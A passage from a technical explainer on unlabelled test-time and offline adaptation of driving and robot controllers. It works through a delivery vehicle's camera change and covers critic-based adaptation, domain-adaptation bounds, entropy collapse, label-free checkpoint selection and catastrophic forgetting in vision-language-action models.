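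A test with degraded images is closer to the delivery vehicle's change of sensor. In simulated low light, SparseDrive-S had a path error of 0.577 m. RoCA's training in the source domain reduced it to 0.564 m, and the unlabelled update reduced it to 0.531 m, slightly better than the 0.547 m from ordinary labelled fine-tuning. With motion blur, the error was 0.729 m for the unchanged model, 0.589 m after the unlabelled update and 0.573 m after labelled fine-tuning.

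An operator needs the Gaussian process as well as the controller, and building it requires labelled driving data from the source domain. The old camera's recordings might be sufficient if they include enough good driving. The uncertainty estimate also does not detect the height error. A kerb seen through the raised camera can produce a familiar token, so the Gaussian process would predict the wrong path with a small σ², and the loss would give that label a high weight.

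### QMAX and TEMPO: raising a critic's estimate

A critic provides a training signal that doesn't come from the controller's own choice of action. In the walking-robot experiments by Alfarra and colleagues, the critic Q estimates the future reward from taking action a after observation o. Their simpler method, QMAX, freezes the critic and changes the policy so that its actions get higher estimates:

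L_QMAX = −(1/B) Σᵢ Q(oᵢ, π(oᵢ; θ))

The sum covers a batch of B stored observations and requires no rewards. The critic in these experiments uses the same sensor readings as the policy. Developers often give the critic extra information from the simulator, but such a critic would be useless on a real robot.

The critic is also in an unfamiliar domain, so its estimates contain errors, and an update that searches for high estimates will tend to find actions that the critic overrates. TEMPO, the extended method, addresses this in two ways. It uses a critic that outputs a probability distribution Z over possible values, and it rewards entropy in that distribution:

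L_TEMPO = −(1/B) Σᵢ [ Q(oᵢ, aᵢ) + λ H(Z(oᵢ, aᵢ)) ], with aᵢ = π(oᵢ; θ) and λ = 0.5

Centaur lowers the entropy of the choice between driving directions, making that choice more decisive. TEMPO raises the entropy of the critic's estimates by steering the policy away from actions for which those estimates are suspiciously precise. In one difficult test, QMAX reduced the critic's entropy from 1.15 to 1.05, while TEMPO increased it to 1.41 and the robot walked better.

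TEMPO also adds a memory of about 16,000 observations, which keeps those with the lowest estimated value and samples the worst of them most often. This sampling would be a bad idea with pseudo-labels, but TEMPO's training signal comes from the critic, so the policy can learn from hard states as long as the critic still ranks actions correctly in them.

The simulations covered two four-legged robots, Go1 and Go2, and a humanoid, G1. Go2's reward under its original conditions is 25.6.

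| Robot and change | No adaptation | QMAX | TEMPO | Gain from TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, 2 kg on the calf, slightly rough ground | 19.9 | 20.7 | 21.2 | 7% |
| Go2, 7.5 kg on the torso | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 39% |
| Go1, 10 kg on the torso | 6.8 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 62% |
| Go2, very rough ground | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 64% |
| G1, 5 kg on the torso | 10.0 | 17.4 | 18.5 | 85% |
| Go2, 5 kg on the torso, rough ground | 7.8 | 9.9 | 14.6 | 87% |

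The paper reports improvements of up to 80% in its abstract and up to 50% in its introduction. The higher figure is close to the best individual results, which are 85% and 87%. The lower figure matches the 49.8% rise in mean reward across four combinations of a torso load with slippery or rough ground. The 26.1% rise across all eight combinations of load and ground, including those with a load on the calf, is a better guide to what to expect.

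Even that may be too optimistic for many robots, because Alfarra and colleagues trained most of these policies on flat ground without randomising the conditions. Such policies have more room to improve than ones trained for varied loads and surfaces. TEMPO also helped a policy trained with randomisation on rough ground and a controller with built-in adaptation.

A real Go2 with weights of 3 and 2 kg attached to its two left calves adapted for four minutes using its onboard processor. Its average score for following five speed commands, each tested in five three-second trials, rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of a possible 150. Scores improved for every command, by 2% to 15%. The experiment used short trials and only one arrangement of weights, and it did not include a comparison with QMAX on the real robot.

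To test for forgetting, Alfarra and colleagues exposed simulated policies to increasingly heavy loads, then removed the load and froze the weights. Policies adapted with QMAX and TEMPO immediately walked as well as the original. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original policy only reduced the reward under load. In experiments by Rusak and colleagues, however, entropy minimisation on the most heavily corrupted images reduced classifiers' accuracy on ordinary photographs from 74.2% to 68.0%. The walking result is encouraging, but the updates used a very low learning rate, and returning to walking without a load is easier than returning to an old camera's images.

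Even if the delivery vehicle's developer supplied a critic, the critic would have to estimate values from camera images, whereas the robots' critics used measurements such as joint angles and speeds.

### Running the same losses on a stored log

| Method | When it updated in the experiments | Amount of training | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | During use | One step per plan, from four earlier frames | The planner's own scores |
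| QMAX and TEMPO | During use | One step per 128 control steps | A frozen critic |
| RoCA | Offline | Ten passes over the target data | A frozen Gaussian process |

All these losses can be computed from stored observations, but moving a live method offline changes what it does. Centaur uses frames from the last second and a half to adjust the planner to what the car is approaching, such as a roundabout. An offline version would fit a single set of weights to make the planner more decisive across ten hours of driving. Centaur's 2.3-point gain came from live adaptation, so it is weak evidence about whether the offline version would help.

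Running QMAX or TEMPO offline mainly removes feedback on how the updated policy behaves. If a live update makes the robot stumble, the memory soon fills with observations of stumbling, and later updates can respond to them. With a stored log, the policy can drift towards actions that the critic overrates, and there are no new observations of what those actions lead to.

Repeated passes over the same log are a particular problem for entropy minimisation because it increases the model's confidence until every prediction is certain, whereas a supervised loss penalises confident mistakes. A log of 360,000 frames gives about 1,400 steps per pass in batches of 256, or 14,000 steps in ten passes. Rusak and colleagues found that both entropy minimisation and robust pseudo-labels collapsed after enough passes, and they used labelled images to decide when to stop. Repetition also weakens confidence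 thresholds. As the model becomes more confident, frames excluded on the first pass are accepted on later ones, whether or not their labels have improved.

The simplest precaution is to compute the pseudo-labels once, before training, and keep them fixed. The student can still learn the teacher's mistakes, but those mistakes cannot compound from one pass to the next. RoCA takes this precaution only in part, because its Gaussian process is fixed but the encoder that supplies its input tokens is still changing.

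On routes driven with both cameras, plans computed from the old camera's images are better labels than plans computed from the new camera's images, because they contain the controller's ordinary errors but not those caused by the new camera. The operator then needs pseudo-labels from the new images only for recordings that cannot be repeated, such as those of a snowfall or a street festival. If the two sets of plans differ greatly on the shared routes, that would be a reason to leave the unrepeatable recordings out.

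## Why a falling adaptation loss can mean worse control

All the losses described so far can fall while the vehicle drives worse. Feature alignment training does not account for part of the error, which learning theory identifies. A useless model can reach the lowest possible value of a loss based on its own outputs.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Suppose the controller only had to decide whether each frame shows an obstacle. Let h be a rule for deciding this, with error rate ε_S(h) in the source domain and ε_T(h) in the target domain. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Apart from a term for the limited number of recordings, it is

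ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d + λ*

- ε_S(h) is the source error, which the operator can measure on labelled frames from the old camera.
- d is a distance between the domains. Any two rules that the model could represent will disagree on some share of the frames in each domain, and d is the largest possible difference between those two shares. Estimating it requires no labels. (Zhao and colleagues print ½d, but the ½ belongs to an older definition that makes d twice as large.)
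- λ* is the best joint error, the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that a single rule can achieve.

The omitted term shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of independent frames, and the delivery vehicle's ten-hour log may be equivalent to only about 1,800 independent frames.

Feature alignment reduces d, but the operator cannot check how it affects λ*. Suppose the encoder sorts frames into groups A and B, in the same proportions in both domains, and in the source domain the frames in A show an obstacle and those in B do not. If the same is true in the target domain, one rule is correct in both domains and λ* = 0. If the obstacles are in B instead, any rule that classifies a group correctly in one domain misclassifies it in the other, and λ* = 1. The unlabelled features are identical in both cases, so only target labels can distinguish the two.

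*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls the corresponding term in its bound intractable for the same reason. According to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), researchers used to assume that the joint error was insignificant and neglected it. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out that if the joint error is large, the bound guarantees nothing about the target domain. Some later bounds avoid λ*. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace it with the error that one domain's correct rule makes in the other domain, but computing that error still requires target labels.

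Alignment can increase λ*. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the right answer is "yes" above −0.5. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" below 1.5. The rule "yes between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no errors in either domain, so λ* = 0. An encoder then adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features now spread evenly from 0 to 1, so d = 0. But the right answer is now "yes" for the upper half of the source features and the lower half of the target features. A rule with no source errors now gets every target input wrong, and λ* has risen to 1.

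### When obstacles become more or less common

A change in how often obstacles appear is enough to make alignment harmful. Suppose obstacles appear in 10% of source frames and 50% of target frames. The source features form one group for obstacles and another for clear road, and the frozen action head brakes for the obstacle group.

If training aligns the overall feature distributions perfectly, 10% of target frames end up in the obstacle group and 90% in the clear-road group. Even if every frame in the obstacle group shows an obstacle, the remaining obstacle frames, 40% of all target frames, are in the clear-road group. The controller therefore classifies at least four in five obstacle frames as clear road.

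If the proportions are reversed, so that obstacles appear in 50% of source frames but only 10% of target frames, alignment puts 50% of target frames in the obstacle group. The vehicle then brakes unnecessarily in at least 40% of all target frames, or 44% of the clear ones. In general, suppose a controller makes no errors on the source data, and obstacles appear in a share p_S of source frames and p_T of target frames. Perfect alignment then makes it misclassify at least |p_T − p_S| of the target frames.

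The alignment loss is lowest when this happens. A correct encoder would put half of the target frames in the obstacle group, and the discriminator would keep penalising it because the proportion in the source domain is different.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general inequality, which also covers partial alignment and separate encoders for the two domains:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²

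Here Y is the right answers, Z is the features, and d_JS is a distance between distributions that ranges from 0 to 1. The inequality applies when the answers differ between the domains at least as much as the features do. For the example with 10% and 50%, it shows that the joint error under perfect alignment is at least 0.07, a much weaker bound than the 0.40 obtained by counting frames. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from a bound of this type that learning invariant features while minimising source error is fundamentally flawed when the proportions of the answers differ between domains.

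Zhao and colleagues also tested a discriminator-based method on four pairs of handwritten-digit and house-number datasets with different proportions of each digit. Target-domain accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept rising. The datasets also differ in style, so unequal proportions may not be the only cause of the decline. Tests on artificially unbalanced data gave similar results.

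The delivery vehicle's operator could easily create such a difference by comparing old recordings from quiet residential streets with new ones from a shopping street. Staging rare events only for the new camera would have the same effect. Training on matched pairs from both cameras avoids the problem.

### Collapse and gradual drift

A model that gives the same answer to every image with complete certainty is useless, but its entropy is zero, the lowest possible loss.

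Niu, Wu and colleagues recorded such a collapse in an image classifier with 1,000 classes (*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, 2023). As the classifier adapted to images with severe noise, it began to assign them all to one class. The size of the gradient jumped when the collapse began, then fell to almost zero. With moderate noise, the classifier adapted well. The images were in random order, so shuffling a stored log may not prevent collapse.

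This failure may not show in an average. Another experiment tested 15 kinds of image corruption separately, with images that arrived sorted by class. Entropy minimisation lowered one classifier's average accuracy from 30.6% to 22.0%. Its accuracy fell from 33.6% to 1.8% in fog but rose from 28.4% to 49.4% on pixelated images. A second classifier's average accuracy rose from 29.9% to 47.3%, but its accuracy fell from 15.8% to 7.7% in snow and from 26.3% to 12.0% in frost. The delivery vehicle's operator should therefore check each kind of weather and lighting separately.

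Niu and colleagues propose a method called SAR with three safeguards:

1. It skips images whose entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum, because their predictions are unreliable and some produce large, harmful gradients.
2. It favours weights whose entropy stays low when the weights change slightly, so that a bad gradient does less damage.
3. It restores the original weights when a running average of the entropy falls below a small threshold.

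The third safeguard is to treat a very low loss as a warning, and an operator reading a training curve can do the same. SAR raised the two averages to 37.2% and 58.0%, but the first classifier's accuracy still fell from 40.4% to 23.9% in snow and from 18.7% to 7.1% on elastically distorted images. A follow-up, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), adds penalties on the features because they can collapse too.

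A collapsed planner might drive straight ahead regardless of the camera input. Comparing its plans with a recorded path might not reveal this, since always driving straight had a low steering error on Wayve's rural road. The operator can also measure how much the plans vary across the log before and after the update.

Errors can also accumulate slowly. Suppose a model relabels the log before each pass, and each pass corrects 5% of the wrong labels but spoils 2% of the right ones. The share of wrong labels e then changes to

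e′ = 0.95e + 0.02(1 − e)

In this invented example, the error rate rises from 10% to 11.3% after one pass and 19.6% after ten, and eventually settles near 29%. No single pass would look alarming, and the loss can fall throughout because the model's predictions match its own labels more and more closely. The example illustrates the gradual degradation that Hoang and colleagues identified on recurring streams. Keeping the pseudo-labels fixed prevents errors from compounding in this way.

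No existing method removes these risks altogether. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, compared ten methods using a benchmark called TTAB and found three common problems:

- Choosing hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, is extremely difficult, because in live adaptation each batch affects the ones after it.
- The benefit depends heavily on the quality and properties of the original model.
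- Even with the best settings, no method handled all common kinds of shift.

Working offline makes the first problem easier because the operator can rerun an update from the same starting point with different settings. However, it does not show which resulting model drives best.

### P²-TTA: lower path error, more collisions

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues measured path error and collisions separately, which makes it possible to see one improve while the other gets worse. Their method, P²-TTA, adapts driving models during use with the joint loss

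L_joint = L_entropy + L_motion

L_entropy is the average entropy of outputs such as detected objects. L_motion checks the planner's previous prediction against what the car did:

L_motion = ‖ p̂ − p_observed ‖²

Here p̂ is the position that the planner, given the previous frame, predicts for the present moment, and p_observed is the car's actual position. At each frame, the method proceeds as follows:

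1. It takes one gradient step on L_joint, changing only the scales and offsets in selected normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.
2. It clips each changed parameter to within 0.005 of a reference θ*, a running average of that parameter's earlier values.
3. It recomputes L_motion for the same frame. If the step has not lowered it, the method rolls back to the previous parameters.
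4. It updates the reference: θ* ← 0.8θ* + 0.2θ.

Fang and colleagues state that this changes 0.11% of a model's parameters on average, but their parameter counts give about 0.011%.

The test used six driving models and recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with severe artificial noise added to the images. The models adapted frame by frame and returned to their original weights after each scene. The table gives the average path error and collision rate over three seconds, in open loop.

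| Model | Path error (m): clean → noisy → adapted | Collision rate (%): clean → noisy → adapted |
|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 → 5.29 → 4.60 | 1.61 → 5.13 → 4.03 |
| UniAD | 0.94 → 1.38 → 1.25 | 0.29 → 0.95 → 0.72 |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 → 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.07 → 0.31 → 0.28 |
| SparseDrive | 1.13 → 1.50 → 1.40 | 0.30 → 1.30 → 0.85 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 → 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.08 → 0.29 → 0.23 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 → 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.18 → 0.25 → 0.23 |

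Fang and colleagues report the share of the damage that adaptation undid:

recovery = (noisy − adapted) / (noisy − clean)

On average, adaptation recovered 36.4% of the added path error and 30.0% of the added collisions. CoIRL-AD raised the path average considerably by recovering 94.8% of an added error of only 2 cm, while the other five models averaged 24.7%. UniAD recovered 34.8% of its added collisions, but after adaptation it still collided about 2.5 times as often as on clean images.

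Other kinds of degradation gave similar results. Mean recovery of path error was 57.6% in artificial fog, 26.0% in snow and 24.7% under changed brightness. For collisions it was 23.3%, 19.9% and 32.2% respectively. The method also helped without artificial corruption. Adaptation reduced the path error of a SparseDrive model trained only in Boston from 1.06 to 0.90 m in one district of Singapore, but only from 1.32 to 1.25 m in another.

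To find out which parts mattered, Fang and colleagues removed them one at a time from the UniAD version. "Stabilisation" in the next table means the averaged reference, clipping and rollback together.

| Version | Path error recovered (%) | Added collisions recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy only, no stabilisation | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| Motion only, no stabilisation | 13.6 | 4.5 |
| Both losses, no stabilisation | 13.6 | 21.2 |
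| Entropy only, stabilised | 1.4 | 18.9 |
| Motion only, stabilised | 20.2 | −6.3 |
| Both losses, without the averaged reference | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| Both losses, without clipping | 15.2 | 4.5 |
| Both losses, without rollback | 21.5 | −1.5 |
| Full method | 29.5 | 34.8 |

The stabilised version that used the motion loss alone kept an update only if it lowered that loss. Its path error fell, but its collision rate rose from 0.95% to 0.99%. That increase is two or three frames in a validation set of about 6,000, so it may be due to chance. Even so, this version recovered a fifth of the lost path accuracy without reducing collisions, which is possible because a path can be closer on average to the one the driver took and still pass too close to a parked car.

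Stabilisation had its clearest effect between frames 21 and 25 of the SparseDrive test scenes. Without it, adaptation increased the path error by 27.5% of the gap, while the full method reduced the error by 25.8% of the gap. Over the next five frames, the unstabilised model again did better than no adaptation, so the setback was temporary rather than a steady drift.

### What carries over from P²-TTA to a stored log

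The operator can compute both losses offline, but what L_motion teaches depends on who drove. People drove the cars in nuScenes, so the observed position was an example of competent driving and served as a label for the next moment. The old controller steered the delivery vehicle while the log was recorded, so training on L_motion would teach the updated controller to stop too far from kerbs, as the old one did.

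The motion loss also depends on accurate position measurements. When Fang and colleagues added blur and position errors of up to 1 m to UniAD's input, adaptation still recovered at least 57.5% of the lost path accuracy. At 2 m, with larger heading errors as well, it recovered 3.9%, and at 4 m the path error increased slightly. A vehicle that estimates its position from wheel speeds alone will accumulate errors over a long route, but much smaller ones between two frames.

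The clipping in step 2 would hardly restrain a long offline run. Because the reference follows the parameters, it can move by up to 0.001 per step. That adds up to at most 0.04 over a scene of about 40 frames, but could reach 14 over the 14,000 steps of ten passes through the vehicle's log, a large change for normalisation scales, which usually start at 1. Fang and colleagues note that the method sets no limit on the total distance from the original weights.

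Fang and colleagues also ran five models in closed loop on ten simulated routes with noisy images. The driving score rose for all five. TransFuser++ improved from 50.01 to 59.34 and collided on four routes instead of seven, but it still completed only two successfully. SparseDriveV2 collided on eight routes both before and after adaptation. Where several configurations were available, the results are for the one with the highest score after adaptation. They could choose it because the simulator scored each run, whereas an operator with only an unlabelled log has no such score.

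### Choosing a checkpoint or hyperparameters without labels

A training run produces a series of checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and the last is often not the best one to deploy. In *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers with several alignment and self-training methods. In one run, which adapted a classifier from clip art to paintings, accuracy ended over 17 points below its peak.

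The simplest label-free scores are unreliable because they use quantities that training already changes. *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested nine strengths of the adaptation loss on 12 transfers between sets of object images, then used different scores to choose the strength. The table shows how many accuracy points, on average, the chosen model fell below the best one for two adaptation methods.

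| Score used for the choice | CDAN | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on source data | 10.7 | 5.2 |
| Low entropy on target data | 3.9 | 26.2 |
| Mutual information on target data | 4.4 | 14.4 |
| Mutual information plus source accuracy | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

MI = H(mean of p) − mean of H(p)

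Mutual information rewards confidence but penalises a model that gives every image the same answer, so it can detect complete collapse. As the adaptation loss became stronger, accuracy rose and then fell, while both entropy and mutual information kept improving. When Chen and colleagues trained directly on mutual information, the score could rise while accuracy dropped sharply, even when they added source accuracy to the score.

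Mutual information also favours balanced predictions, which are wrong for most driving logs. If obstacles appear in 10% of frames, a perfect detector has a mutual information of 0.33. A detector that confidently reports obstacles in half the frames scores 0.69, even though most of its alarms are false.

Deep Embedded Validation (DEV) tries to estimate the target error itself. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, take labelled source examples and weight each one's loss by how much more common its features z are in the target domain:

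target error ≈ average of w(z) · loss, with w(z) = p_target(z) / p_source(z)

The weights come from a small network trained to tell the domains apart. In the earlier example, if the features correctly separate obstacles from clear road in both domains, obstacle frames get a weight of 5 and clear frames a weight of 0.56, so errors on obstacles count for more, as they should. After perfect alignment, however, both domains have the same feature distribution, so every weight is 1. DEV's estimate then equals the source error, which may be zero even though the controller misreads at least 40% of the target frames.

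The estimate fails because DEV assumes that the same features have the same correct answer in both domains. The raised camera breaks that assumption as well, so DEV would score plans using the old camera's distances. DEV also needs source features wherever there are target features, because otherwise the weights can grow without limit.

Scores for choosing models without target labels tend to do worse when other researchers test them. You et al. reported that models chosen with DEV came close to those chosen with target labels. When Chen et al. tested seven settings of CDAN on 12 transfers, DEV's choices were 4.07 points below the best model on average and 16.9 points below it in the worst case. Soft neighbourhood density (SND), which favours models that group target features tightly, averaged 11.4 points below the best. SND's developers had published results for only two of the 12 transfers,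 where it fell 2.62 and 0.68 points short. SND also cannot detect a model that maps every image to the same features.

Chen and colleagues' own score averaged 0.67 points below the best. It sums accuracy on the source data, how often an image and an altered copy receive the same answer, and the diversity of the answers. They included the altered copies because alignment can pull some target images into the wrong class. In one run, target accuracy peaked in the first epoch, before the features had aligned, and the features of an image that was later misclassified moved away from those of its altered copy. A similar check for a planner could compare its plans for the original frames with its plans for slightly blurred or darkened copies. But a planner that misjudges every distance by the same factor would pass, because its plans would be equally wrong for both.

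Yang and colleagues found that two common measures of the distance between domains had correlations of about −0.75 and −0.65 with accuracy, too weak to select a model. Their Transfer Score combines mutual information with how clearly the target features form clusters and how evenly the classifier divides the feature space among the classes. In the same preliminary test, its correlation with accuracy was 0.97. To choose a checkpoint, they wait until the score varies by less than 1% over three epochs and take the highest in that window. Averaged over three runs each, the results included:

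| Method and transfer | Last epoch (%) | Chosen epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, synthetic → real images | 49.2 | 66.6 |
| SAFN, synthetic → real images | 58.8 | 74.0 |
| SAFN, clip art → paintings | 29.6 | 41.0 |
| DANN, paintings → clip art | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| MDD, clip art → paintings | 42.9 | 42.5 |

This is good evidence against always taking the last checkpoint, but weaker evidence that the score would help with a controller, because a planner that outputs a path doesn't divide its feature space into classes. Any such score must also fail on some shifts, as Garg and colleagues proved for accuracy estimates from unlabelled data.

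For an operator about to put a vehicle back on the pavement, a few target labels are probably more useful as a check than as training data, although You et al. object to using them for selection and ask why a researcher who has some should not train on them instead. With 400 independent labelled frames, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a fall of 17 points but too large to rank two checkpoints that differ by one point. To be independent, the frames have to come from many different places and days.

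The delivery vehicle's operator can also hold out some laps recorded with both cameras. A script then compares each checkpoint's plans from the new camera with the original controller's plans from the old camera, separately for turns, stops and encounters with pedestrians. These laps need no manual labels, and the comparison reveals the height error, which the scores above do not. It cannot detect mistakes that the original controller already made with the old camera, so the operator still needs the attendant's hand-driven sessions. Testing many checkpoints on the same sessions will favour one that happens to suit them, so the operator should reserve at least one session for the final test only.

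## What the adapted controller forgets

A checkpoint that drives well in the held-out sessions may have lost abilities those sessions do not test. If the operator recorded everything in June, the delivery vehicle's controller may have lost the ability to drive on snow during the update, and nothing in the training run would show this. Researchers call such a loss catastrophic forgetting. If the old camera never returns, the controller no longer needs to handle its images, but it must keep the abilities it learned from them, such as stopping for people. If an operator runs one model on vehicles with both cameras, the model must also still work on the old camera's images.

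### How training removes an ability

A network's abilities share weights. The weights that process a snowy kerb also process a dry one, and every training step adjusts them to lower the current loss. If no term in that loss rises when an old ability gets worse, the update can remove that ability.

Take a controller with a single weight w, a source loss of (w − 1)² and a target loss of (w − 2)². It starts at w = 1, the best value for the source domain. Training on the target loss alone moves it to w = 2, where the target loss is 0 and the source loss is 1. Suppose the operator adds a penalty (w − 1)² with weight 1. Training then minimises

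(w − 2)² + (w − 1)²

and stops at w = 1.5, where both losses are 0.25. A penalty three times as strong gives a source loss of 0.06 and a target loss of 0.56. With only one weight, the operator can keep the old ability only by learning less of the new one.

More weights can remove the conflict. Suppose the source loss is still (w − 1)², but the target loss is (w + u − 2)², where u is a second weight that starts at 0. Ordinary training on the target loss moves w from 1 to 1.5 and u from 0 to 0.5, which raises the source loss to 0.25. Both losses would be zero at w = 1 and u = 1, but training doesn't find this solution because the target loss is also zero at w = 1.5 and u = 0.5.

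**Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** steers training towards such solutions by protecting the weights that mattered most before. It minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θ* are the old weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's outputs on old data depend on weight i. In the example, F is positive for w and zero for u, so training changes only u and both losses reach zero. The delivery vehicle's operator could estimate F from old-camera images without labels, because it measures the sensitivity of the controller's own outputs. But the estimate describes the network near its old weights and becomes less accurate as training moves away from them.

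**Replay** mixes old examples into the new training data. If old examples make up a share r of the data, the one-weight controller ends at w = 2 − r, so a 20% share leaves a source loss of 0.64. With the second weight, training eventually reaches w = 1 and u = 1 for any share above zero. This is why a small amount of old data can prevent a lot of forgetting in a large network.

**Co-training** works the same way but usually mixes in general data, such as images paired with questions and answers, to preserve what a VLA learned before it was trained on robot data. It directly protects only the abilities that the added data exercise.

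### Do pretrained robot models resist forgetting?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (March 2026) reports simulated experiments on four groups of ten LIBERO tasks. Within each group, a model learned the tasks one after another from labelled demonstrations. Half of its training data came from examples stored from earlier tasks, each pairing an observation with the right action. With 1,000 stored examples per task, up to 20% of the original data, success on earlier tasks rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points for π₀ and fell by 2.7 for another VLA, GR00T N1.5. Three much smaller controllers without robot pretraining lost 12.7 to 24.5 points.

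In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (May 2026) reported severe forgetting on real robot arms. They trained π₀.₅ on five one-arm tasks, one after another, such as stacking bowls and folding a towel. By the end, its scores on the first four had fallen by an average of 81.0 points out of 100, and its score for hanging up a cup was zero. On five two-arm tasks, the average fall was 68.6 points.

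Zhu and colleagues argue that earlier tests overstate robustness for three reasons:

- Simulated tasks resemble each other more than real ones do.
- The benchmark's tasks may have been in the VLA's pretraining data, so good retention may only show that the model can reactivate memorised skills.
- Some researchers calculate the scaling of the robot's actions from all the tasks before training on the first, which uses information that a real operator would not yet have.

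The main difference between the headline results is simpler, though. The March result describes training with replay, and the May result describes training without it. Both studies tested both conditions:

| | Simulated arms, March | Real arms, May |
|---|---|---|
| Models | π₀ and GR00T N1.5 | π₀.₅ |
| Tasks in each sequence | Ten | Five |
| Score | Complete successes only | Partial credit for each completed step |
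| When forgetting is measured | Average over all later stages | After the last task |
| Change without replay | −56.2 to −75.8 points | −81.0 and −68.6 points |
| Change with 0.2% of old data | −58.3 and −74.7 | −9.0 |
| Change with 2% of old data | −11.7 and −18.4 | +0.3 |
| Change with 20% of old data | +1.6 and −2.7 | +1.5 and +1.9 |

The comparison is approximate because the simulated results without replay cover two groups of tasks. Those with 0.2% and 2% of the old data leave out the most varied group, on which both models forgot more at 2%. Even so, both studies found heavy forgetting without replay and almost none with 20% of the old data. The ranges without replay overlap, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that real data cause more forgetting than simulation. They also measured forgetting only at the end of the sequence, when the models had had the most time to forget the earliest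 tasks.

With very little old data, the real arms forgot much less than the simulated ones. The format of the stored data may explain this. At 0.2%, the simulated store held ten separate moments per task, while the real one held one complete demonstration. The delivery vehicle's operator should therefore store whole encounters, such as the full approach to a crossing, rather than isolated frames.

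The March paper's claim of zero forgetting with about 2% of the data is overstated. The smallest average loss at that level was 4.3 points, for π₀ on one group, and the others ranged from 11.7 to 52.5 points. The three objections from Zhu and colleagues may still be correct, but neither study isolates them, which would require testing the same model with the same replay on both kinds of task.

EWC helped much less than replay. In the simulated tests, it reduced π₀'s loss from 69.6 to 60.8 points on one group and from 56.2 to 54.3 on another. GR00T's loss rose slightly on the first group and fell slightly on the second.

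### Settings that changed the result

Zhu and colleagues also varied how often training drew on the store of old data. When 5% of batches came from old data, the model lost 21.1 points on earlier tasks. At 10% it lost 8.8, and at 20% it gained 1.5. At 50% it gained 8.7, but it learned new tasks less well.

The mix of tasks in the replay store also mattered. When one-arm and two-arm tasks alternated, 20% replay no longer protected the two-arm skills. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the one-arm demonstrations, which trained the model to suppress movements of the idle arm. They raised the replay share to 30% and drew two-arm examples twice as often as one-arm ones. After both changes, the average loss over the ten-task sequence was 2.7 points.

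Some apparent forgetting comes from the software around the network. Robot software usually rescales actions to a standard range before training, then converts the model's outputs back. Suppose an output of 1 meant 2 m/s for the delivery vehicle, and a script recalculates the scaling from a slower log so that it now means 1.5 m/s. The vehicle would drive at three quarters of its former speed even if no weight had changed. Zhu and colleagues got the best results by keeping the first task's scaling throughout. The operator should keep the old scaling or convert the weights to match the new one.

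The measure can also mislead. With 2% of old data on the most varied simulated group, GR00T lost 52.5 points and one of the small controllers lost only 30.8. But GR00T had been succeeding in about 85% of attempts, and the small controller in about 32%, so the small controller had lost nearly everything it knew. Dividing by the original score corrects for this:

relative forgetting = (score after learning − later score) / score after learning

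### Freezing part of the network

Updating only the encoder and freezing the action head may not preserve old behaviour. In the simulated experiments, π₀ learned a new task with only ten stored moments from each earlier one, and the researchers then combined parts of the model from before and after this training. In all four groups, the new vision-language part with the old action head did worse on the previous task than the old vision-language part with the new head. In the first combination, the old head was receiving features unlike those it had learned to use.

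Training only the head did not prevent forgetting either. GR00T still lost about 75 points without replay, even though its vision and language parts stayed frozen. Old abilities depend on the head matching those parts, and training either side can break the match.

Some of what looks lost may still be in the weights. When π₀ was retrained on all the demonstrations of a task it had apparently forgotten, it regained its best score in 6 to 11% of the original training steps, while a small controller needed 33 to 187%. However, this recovery required labelled demonstrations. For the delivery vehicle, restoring the old weights from disk would be easier, but it would also undo the adaptation.

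### Losing general vision

A VLA can also forget what it learned before robot training. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on robot data and tested it on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a named object is in a picture. Its score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of general question-and-answer data did not prevent the collapse.

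The model that scored 0.04% had probably stopped giving answers in a form that the test could score. If it had only lost the ability to recognise objects, it would still have been right about half the time by guessing yes or no. Results for OpenVLA, another robot model, suggest the same problem. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that OpenVLA scored zero on ten of twelve visual question tests. One of these was the English version of a test on which it scored 43.0 in Chinese.

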